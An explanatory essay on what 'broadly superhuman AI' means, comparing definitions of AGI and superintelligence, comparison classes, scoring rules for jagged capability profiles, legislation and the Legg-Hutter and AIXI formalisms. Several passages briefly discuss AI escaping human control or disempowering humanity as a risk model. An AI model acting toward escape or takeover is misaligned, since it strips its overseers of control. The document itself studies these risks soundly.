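# Broadly Superhuman AI: What It Would Mean for AI to Outperform Humans at Achieving Real-World Goals

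## What the threshold is and why it is discussed

Broadly superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at achieving real-world goals in nearly all domains. The threshold is the point at which such systems first exist. AI had not reached it by December 2026. Writers on AI risk give it particular attention because humans have so far been the best planners on Earth, and most of the ways people keep control of machines rely on that.

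Suppose an investor opens a bank account for an AI system and gives it one instruction, to build a profitable company. The system studies the market, chooses a product, writes the software, hires contractors and bargains with suppliers. In the fourth month it finds that customers are not coming back, works out why, and changes the product. A system past the threshold would do this better than any human founder, and better than a team of founders, engineers and lawyers. If the same system were given a different aim, such as getting the best terms in a merger negotiation, it would beat the human professionals there too. People disagree about how large a team the AI has to beat, and with what tools.

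### Breadth, superiority and the pursuit of goals

The threshold combines breadth, superiority over humans and the pursuit of goals in the world. Each of these can occur without the others.

The best chess engines beat every human player but can do nothing else, so they are superhuman without being broadly superhuman. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, excludes two of the company's own systems from superintelligence because they are also too narrow: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

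A chess engine pursues checkmate, a goal that lies inside the game, whereas a real-world goal can be pursued through any action the situation allows, including those the rules of a game never mention. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on advanced AI, illustrates the difference with tic-tac-toe. Under the rules, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. In an actual game against a person, a machine strongly set on winning might sabotage its opponent.

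An AI can be broad without being superhuman. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which would attempt almost any subject but could barely write a coherent paragraph. Musser treats level of ability and generality as independent dimensions. The pursuit of goals is a third. A program could answer questions on contract law, cooking and topology better than any expert, yet do nothing beyond answering. It would be broad and superhuman without pursuing any goal in the world.

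A system can also be persistent without being competent. A trading program told to double its owner's money might trade day and night, trying a new tactic after every loss, until the account is empty. It pursues one outcome throughout but is bad at achieving it, so nobody would fear being outwitted by it.

### The basic terms

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, learn to predict the next word of a text, and in doing so pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. An agent is a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. Developers turn models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and running them in a loop, where the result of each step feeds into the next. The passive question-answerer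 above could become an agent in this way without learning anything new.

A goal is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is organised, so that if one route fails, the system tries another. The word does not imply feelings or desires, and researchers disagree about when a system really has a goal and when it only appears to. A cognitive task is work that consists of handling information, such as proving a theorem, drafting a contract or planning a sales campaign. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay on where AI development should stop, gives a rough test, which is whether people do the job mostly by computer or over the phone. Achieving something in the world usually also requires other actions, such as a builder laying bricks or an official signing a permit.

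Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary a great deal. Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median human, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks already. Keep the Future Human reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or beats top experts at essentially all human cognitive tasks, and asks readers to picture the ten most competent people they know rolled into one person who speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call superintelligence. By his own standard, AGI arrived some years ago, with the first language models that could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Listeners therefore learn little from a claim that AGI is near,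 or already here, unless the speaker defines the term.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ mainly in which humans the AI is compared with. Some writers use the best individual, while Genewein and colleagues use a large, well-coordinated group of experts. *Keep the Future Human* compares dealing with such a system to negotiating with a more advanced civilization.

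The threshold differs from both AGI and ASI. An AGI at the level of the median human would fall short of it, since many people would still do better at any given goal. ASI must outperform humans by a wide margin, while any lead is enough to meet the threshold. Most writers define AGI and ASI by what a system can do, but the threshold also requires that the system use its abilities to pursue goals.

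Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff might last months and a slow one decades. Genewein and colleagues treat the speed of takeoff as an open question.

### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to Bostrom's superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the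 last invention people ever needed to make.

*Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the full passage, in which Good's conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's definition requires the machine to be better than any single very clever person across a broad range of abilities, but it doesn't mention goals. The condition partly fills that gap, because it makes more sense to ask for docility from a machine that might act on its own account than from one that only answers questions.

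The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the connection with goals explicit in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which steps would bring about a given result). He chose this sense because it matters most for predicting what a system would do. A system could be very bad at moral reflection, or lack anything like human beliefs and desires, and still strongly influence the world. Bostrom also argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Even a very intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis does not address which goals real AI systems are likely to have, or how strongly a given system pursues any goal at all.

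Two years later, in the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any mind whose cognitive performance far exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Most later writers start from this definition. Bostrom took it to mean general dominance at goal-oriented behaviour, and set aside whether such a mind would be conscious.

Critics of the book objected that its argument shifts between three meanings of "intelligence": the ability to do most of what human minds can do, a single quantity that can grow, and skill at planning. An excellent planner might still be a poor scientist or a clumsy persuader, so a conclusion that follows from one meaning may not follow from another. The objection is strong against anyone who infers breadth from planning skill alone, but weaker against the threshold, because a claim that AI has crossed it requires separate evidence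 of breadth and of success in pursuing goals.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, similarly objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a single well-defined value. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answers that the single number is only a simplification. Even if we described an AI by a profile of abilities, the question of how much power it has over the future would remain. The reply quotes a passage in which Bostrom argues that very little would follow from an AI having an IQ of 6,455, because the AI might consist of tricks for solving the puzzles in intelligence tests. This is a good reason to define the threshold by results in the world rather than by a test score.

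### Why this point gets so much attention

Past the threshold, humans could no longer rely on out-thinking or outmanoeuvring an AI system whose aims conflicted with theirs. They still can with today's narrow systems. For example, someone who loses every game to a chess engine can switch it off, because the engine has no abilities outside chess. Humans could not fall back on other abilities in this way against a broadly superhuman AI. In the merger negotiation, a human side that was weaker on the finances might hope to compensate by reading people better or knowing the regulator, but the AI would be ahead on both.

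Arbital gives a more exact version of the thought. Let U stand for whatever the system is trying to bring about, and let E[U | π] stand for how much of it one should expect if the system follows plan π. Suppose somebody predicts that a superintelligence will follow plan π₀, and a human then finds another plan, π₁, for which

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁].

The discovery counts against the prediction, because if a human can see that π₁ serves the system's goal better, so can the system. It will probably follow π₁ or something better that no human has thought of. Arbital compares this to share prices. An ordinary investor without private information cannot know that Microsoft's stock will rise by 20 percent in the next six months, because the price would already reflect any available evidence of the rise. For the same reason, a rival company could not safely base its strategy on a blunder it expects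 the AI to make.

The argument applies in full only to a system that is far better than humans, or already performs perfectly, in every cognitive domain. An AI that had barely crossed the threshold could still make mistakes that an alert person would catch. The argument also doesn't imply that any system would be all-powerful. Arbital stresses that even a superintelligence would have limited knowledge and resources, but adds that something with limits can still be far too powerful for people to withstand. MIRI compares humans with chimpanzees. Human power is limited, yet human intelligence and accumulated knowledge give people a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

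Davis doubted that greater ability would translate into that sort of advantage. He argued that elephants have larger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent compared with them, and that running faster only saves time. MIRI replies that saving time could be enough. A hypothetical AI that reasoned a million times faster than a human scientist would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and some 2,700 years in a day. MIRI concedes that thinking speed would matter less wherever a discovery had to wait for a new particle accelerator. But in a merger negotiation, which involves no such wait, the slower party would be at a serious disadvantage.

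A system's superior ability endangers people only if the system uses it to pursue something they do not want. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* attributes the difficulty to systems that keep pursuing the same preferred states across contexts, which can make them hard to predict, intervene on and govern. Whether advanced AI would have harmful aims is a separate dispute. The trouble may also begin before the threshold. Arbital itself expects most of the problems of keeping AI in line with human intentions to appear before full superintelligence.

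### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems are now strongest in mathematics and software. Recent results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. Performance in other areas is uneven, and they describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI in the 1990s when few other researchers did, has been using Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he could not do alone, though it works faster.

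## Superhuman at which tasks, and compared with whom

Whether an AI system has reached the threshold depends partly on which humans it is compared with and how long they have to prepare. In the merger negotiation, it might face an ordinary adult, the best dealmaker alive or a bank with two hundred staff, and its opponents might have an afternoon or a year to prepare. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase such as "better than the average human" leaves these choices open. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against rival families of definition. The claim held only under definitions that measure performance on tasks, and failed under those that measure a full psychological profile or how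 efficiently a system learns.

Forecasts also depend on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap arises because full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. The survey predates the advances of 2026, so the dates now matter less than the gap between them.

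### Which humans, and how many of them

A comparison class is the set of humans an AI has to beat, along with how many there are and what tools and time they have. Randomly chosen people make a weak comparison class. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for most jobs, so beating a random adult is little evidence that an AI could do the work. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* adds that most people have so little experience of coding or chess that "better than most humans" means almost nothing for those tasks. Suppose that one adult in a hundred is a lawyer, and that every lawyer drafts contracts better than every non-lawyer. A system as good as the median lawyer would then draft contracts better than 99.5 percent of adults, but half of all lawyers would still do it better.

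Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, count only adults who already have the skill in question. Their framework, Levels of AGI, is a grid. Its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its rows rank performance:

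| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than every human |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the lowest of these levels among general systems, and AlphaFold at the highest among narrow systems. A general system at the highest level would be ASI. They thought such a system might also do things that no human can, such as communicate with animals.

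Percentiles rank individuals, however, and a machine that beats every engineer one at a time might still lose to an engineering department. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* therefore defines a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. The time matters because a system that keeps up with experts on a hundred-day project will probably be far ahead of them on jobs that take a day.

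For Genewein and colleagues, an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. It also finishes in about a tenth of the time, or less. With 20,000 experts, the ASI would need about a year to outperform 200,000 person-years of human work. They chose the number of experts to match an entire research field or a large corporation. In case so many people would get in each other's way, they let the human side use whatever works best, whether that is one brilliant person or a team of the ideal size. A single ASI might also consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

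Their definitions of AGI and ASI leave room for a system between the two that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks. Whether such a system is superhuman depends on whether it is compared with one person across all tasks or with a different expert for each task. It would be superhuman by the first comparison, because no single person could match it at everything, but not by the second, because a good tax lawyer could match it at tax law and a good surgeon at diagnosis.

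### How wide a lead, and over what

Arbital grades performance within a domain on five levels. An infrahuman machine does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most, with some strengths and some weaknesses. A weakly superhuman machine always beats most people and usually beats everyone. A strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs as well as anything could. Arbital reserves "superintelligence" for a machine that is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes optimal performance to cover games like tic-tac-toe, in which no player can do significantly better than a competent human.

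In other domains it is hard to say what would count as a lead. A merger can leave both companies richer, and a negotiator who wins the larger share of a bad deal has not obviously done better than one who takes the smaller share of a good one. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theoretic paper from 2022, addresses this problem with a cautious definition. A superhuman AGI must outperform a representative rational player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any game. Human experts must also agree that its strategy is never below average. This standard is low, since a system could meet it by winning at chess and drawing every other game.

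A lead can also take different forms, and *Keep the Future Human* lists generality, quality and speed. An AI that drafts a contract no better than a good lawyer, but in one minute instead of one day, is superhuman only in speed. That speed might decide a negotiation with a deadline but make no difference in one that lasts a year.

Definitions also differ in which tasks they count. Morris and colleagues include cognitive tasks and what they call metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but they do not require physical work. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that this may miss abilities without a clear economic value, such as emotional intelligence. They also discuss a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into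 $1 million. This is much closer to pursuing a real-world goal than answering exam questions is, but a system that is good at making money could still be bad at other goals, such as running a hospital.

Nobody has settled how many tasks "nearly all" may leave out. Morris and colleagues decline to name a figure, but they expect the required share to be very high and probably below 100 percent, because individual people are inconsistent too and still count as generally intelligent. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid makes generality all or nothing, and propose five levels based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered. Even an agreed figure would not be enough to place a system, because existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, according to *Measuring Progress Toward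 AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the grid.

### The wording of petitions and bills

These details matter more once people want to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". An AI with a small lead on 60 percent of tasks would meet the press release's description but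 fall well short of the introduction's. Both texts also say "all humans", which could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

A U.S. Senate bill from September 2025 sets a lower bar. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, evaluators would look for systems that think at least as well as humans in most domains, can work on their own for long stretches, and might alter themselves to escape human control. This description is closer to the threshold than most definitions of ASI because it includes autonomy, although it only requires systems to think as well as humans, not better.

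A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence. Under the first, a system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they do. Under the second, it qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The comparison in the first test is so loose that a system at the level of the median human, roughly what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, might meet it. The second test needs no comparison with humans, because it concerns what the system could bring about.

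| Definition of superintelligence | Humans to beat | Lead required | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | all humans | significant, unless performance is already optimal | every cognitive domain |
| Morris and colleagues | every individual | any | most of a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | reliably better, and about ten times faster | virtually all domains of human activity |
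| *Statement on Superintelligence* | all humans | significant | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, first test | humans, not further specified | none; a match is enough | a broad range |

### Scoring a jagged profile

The wording matters partly because AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning that they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. If they improved evenly, a system would overtake people at every task at about the same time and soon satisfy every row of the table. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the company's systems as able to beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, yet "still spikey". *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a study from August 2026, found much the same pattern of strengths across the systems it covered. They were strongest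 in factual memory, language and social understanding. Their weaknesses included planning actions and working out the means to an end, the abilities most needed to pursue a goal.

A hypothetical system has scores in ten domains, where 1.0 is the performance of the best human. It scores 2.0 in eight domains, 0.9 in the ninth and 0.2 in the tenth. Whether it is superhuman overall depends on how one combines the scores.

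| Rule | Result | Ahead of the best humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.71 | yes, by a wide margin |
| Geometric mean | about 1.47 | yes |
| Harmonic mean | about 0.99 | not quite |
| Coverage (share of domains above 1.0) | 80% | depends on the share required |
| Minimum | 0.2 | no |

The arithmetic mean suits cases where a surplus in one domain can make up for a shortage in another, such as a firm that sells ten kinds of report and cares only about total output. The harmonic mean suits a project that needs work in every domain. If the scores are speeds and the best humans need one day per domain, they finish the project in 10 days. The AI needs half a day for each of its eight strong domains, 1.1 days for the ninth and 5 days for the tenth. That adds up to 10.1 days, about half of them spent on the tenth domain.

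The geometric mean is useful for tracking progress because doubling a weak score raises it by the same proportion as doubling a strong one. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten measures, including planning, memory and autonomy, and uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. Without a cap on the scores, the penalty is mild. In the example, the tenth score would have to fall below 0.005 to bring the geometric mean under 1. Chojecki avoids this by capping every measure at 1, which would reduce the example's geometric mean from 1.47 to 0.84.

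The minimum is the right figure when an opponent can choose the domain. People fighting this system would try to move the conflict to the tenth domain, where they are five times better. They may not succeed, and the system might do a great deal of damage using only its eight strengths. Coverage comes closest to the wording of the threshold, "nearly all domains", and needs the least information, since it depends only on who is ahead in each domain. But it treats a score of 0.9 the same as a score of 0.2. A sensible test for the threshold would require both high coverage and a minimum score in every important domain, and the imaginary system would fail it.

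Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, offers a formula that makes "nearly all" exact. Let τ be a task drawn at random from some agreed mix, Π(τ) the system's score on it, and δ the share of tasks on which the system may fall short. Its overall score is then

G(δ) = the largest θ for which P(Π(τ) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

or in words, the highest score that the system reaches on at least 1 − δ of the tasks. If the ten domains are equally common, the system in the example gets 2.0 when it may fall short on 20 percent of tasks, 0.9 when it may do so on 10 percent, and 0.2 when it may do so on 5 percent. The result can also jump. At an allowance of exactly 10 percent, a change in the mix that made the weakest domain 10.1 percent of the tasks would cut the score from 0.9 to 0.2. Majumdar proves a general result of this kind, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can overturn a claim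 of generality.

Coverage also depends on how one divides the domains. If someone splits the tenth domain into five, each with a score of 0.2, coverage drops from 80 to 57 percent even though the system hasn't changed.

Each domain score also hides unevenness within the domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience of a model answering one question correctly and then giving a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Such a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because people cannot tell in advance where it will fail. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites other studies showing that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on particular tests, and that extra computation can make answers less accurate. So a score of 2.0 describes a system at a particular setting, on a particular sample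 of questions.

### Humans with better tools

People also get better at things, so the human standard in any comparison keeps rising. An accountant with a spreadsheet outperforms one with a ledger, and an accountant with a good AI model may outperform both. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the human side may use any tool it can build. Humans could then match ASI at any task by first inventing ASI and handing over the work, so no machine could ever count as superintelligent. They therefore freeze the technology at 2010 and allow only ten years, which they judge too little time for the experts to build an ASI of their own.

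Freezing people's tools at a given date gives researchers a standard they can use year after year, but it only compares AI with people using the tools they had then. To find out whether people can compete with an AI system in 2027, researchers need to compare it with people who have the tools of 2027, including AI assistants. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that it would be odd to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety equipment, since few such drivers will be on the road. They conclude that the right choice of tools may depend on the task. The choice is especially awkward in a conflict with an AI, because human negotiators cannot safely rely on assistants that are copies of the system they are negotiating with.

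Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that avoids the problem, under which an AI is superintelligent once help from a large group of humans no longer improves its results. They don't adopt it, partly because it could set a much higher standard.

The standard sometimes changes for a less respectable reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, recall that people once considered mastery of chess a peak of human intellect, then decided that it proved little after computers achieved it. The standard changed even though human players had not become stronger. A definition that states its comparison class and lists its tasks offers some protection against this, since anyone can see when somebody changes it.

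### The case against measuring AI by humans

Some critics would drop the human comparison altogether. Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed mix of tasks, way of combining abilities, or budget of time and resources. Majumdar also argues that humans are not general problem-solvers, since they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for any computer. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

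Much of this is right, but it is a stronger objection to vague claims than to human comparisons. Majumdar's own remedy is to state the tasks, their mix, the measure of performance and the resources. Genewein and colleagues do part of this by specifying how many experts the system is compared with, how long they work and what technology they have, though they leave "virtually all" undefined. The threshold does not depend on whether humans are truly general. The concern is whether people could still achieve their goals against a system pursuing different ones, and judging that requires comparing the two.

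Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any way of weighing these into a single score is arbitrary. One model of intelligence might score a system at 3.56, while an equally plausible one gives a very different figure. The ten-domain example supports their argument. But the problem shrinks as a system's weak spots disappear, and a system that outperforms people in every domain on the list will come out ahead under any choice of weights and under all five rules. Scores are most arbitrary for systems like today's, which are far ahead of people in some domains and far behind in others.

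Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose a different target for AI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They note that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays poorly compared with ordinary chess software. They argue that people think their own intelligence is general because they cannot see their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

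They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They infer that a system with limited resources should do better by specialising. Their goal is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

Measuring learning speed has an advantage over listing current scores. If the imaginary system could raise its 0.2 to 1.5 with a week of practice, a test of learning speed would show people that they couldn't rely on its weakness in that domain. The proposal is less convincing as a replacement for breadth, though. "Any task humans can do" is still a human comparison over a very broad range, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks outside that range count as useful. Learning speeds also have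 to be combined across tasks. If one system learns a new board game in an hour but takes years to learn to negotiate, and another needs a month for each, which of them adapts faster again depends on the weights. The theorem doesn't rule out broad superiority over humans either, because it concerns all possible problems and people care about only a small fraction of them. Several specialists working together as one system could cross the threshold.

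Genewein and colleagues respond to the dispute by declining to draw a precise line. They measure intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle represent. Intelligence is a continuum on that measure, so they consider a rough description of AGI and ASI enough as long as the gap between them is large. They accept that the abilities of actual systems may still be jagged. Their answer is reasonable for studying how AI might get from one level to the other, just as a historian can discuss the growth of cities without deciding how many people make a city. It is less useful to legislators, because the Sanders and Casar bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and the people training a new model would need to know which side of the line it was on.

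## Formal measures of the ability to achieve goals

The Legg-Hutter score is one of several formulas for the ability to achieve goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter derived it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula has a term for each part of that phrase. Genewein and colleagues treat the score as a continuum running from AGI to ASI and beyond.

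### The Legg-Hutter score

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Because the reward defines the goal, the same setup can represent a game, a puzzle or a job.

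The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward one should expect the agent to collect in μ.
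- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program.

Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

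Suppose that only three environments exist, and that a chess engine and a simple learning program collect these rewards in them:

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess engine | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last symbol | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two symbols | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The chess engine scores 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 + 1.0/1,024, or about 0.017. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.2/1,024, or about 0.131, nearly eight times as much. Perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to the engine's total, and the real game would add even less because its rules take far more than 10 bits to write down. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

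The weights are also tiny for environments that resemble ordinary life. An environment that needs a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 1 in 10^301, and a realistic merger negotiation would need a much longer program. Two agents could therefore differ enormously as negotiators and still have almost identical scores. Legg and Hutter can reply that the score measures a general ability to learn, and that an agent with a very high score must do reasonably well in many complex environments too. But they don't know how humans would score. They suspect that people might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. A machine might overtake people on this scale long before or long after it could out-negotiate them.

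The preference for simplicity is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

### AIXI and the upper limit

The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI assumes it could be in any computable environment, and initially assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. In the three-environment example, it would start with a probability of 79.5 percent for the repetition game, 19.9 percent for the alternation game and 0.6 percent for chess. An observation that ruled out the repetition game would raise the probability of the alternation game to 97 percent. Before each move, AIXI considers every possible sequence of future actions and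 responses, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when the information is likely to lead to more reward later, and otherwise uses what it already knows.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that produces μ, but some shorter candidates run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing time, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence.

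No agent can have a higher weighted average score than AIXI, but other agents can still beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the stranger shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived.

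Prior knowledge can matter as much as luck. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI because, unlike Google's driving software, it doesn't start out knowing much about our particular world. Genewein and colleagues answer that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the method used to train a model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised method might still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the tests became more varied.

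AIXI cannot represent itself or an equal opponent, because it considers only computable environments and a world containing AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension that allows for both.

AIXI shows that the scale has a maximum, but this is of little use in estimating how far above humans real machines could score, because nobody knows where humans are on the scale and physical limits on computing keep every real machine below the maximum.

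### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, because some machines have built-in commands for operations that others must spell out. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. This often hardly matters, but in the Legg-Hutter score K is in the exponent, so a shift of 7 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 128.

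Suppose a second machine has chess almost built in, so that chess takes 3 bits, repetition 10 and alternation 12. The chess engine now scores about 0.125, almost five times the learner's score of about 0.026, even though neither agent has changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the problem has no bound by constructing reference machines that give AIXI a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is a machine on which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from the policy will lead to "hell", an environment that gives zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this belief, so it never finds out that the belief is false. It departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

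A bad choice of machine causes a program that only predicts to make a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed. An agent learns only about the actions it takes, so it may never discover that another action would have been better. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

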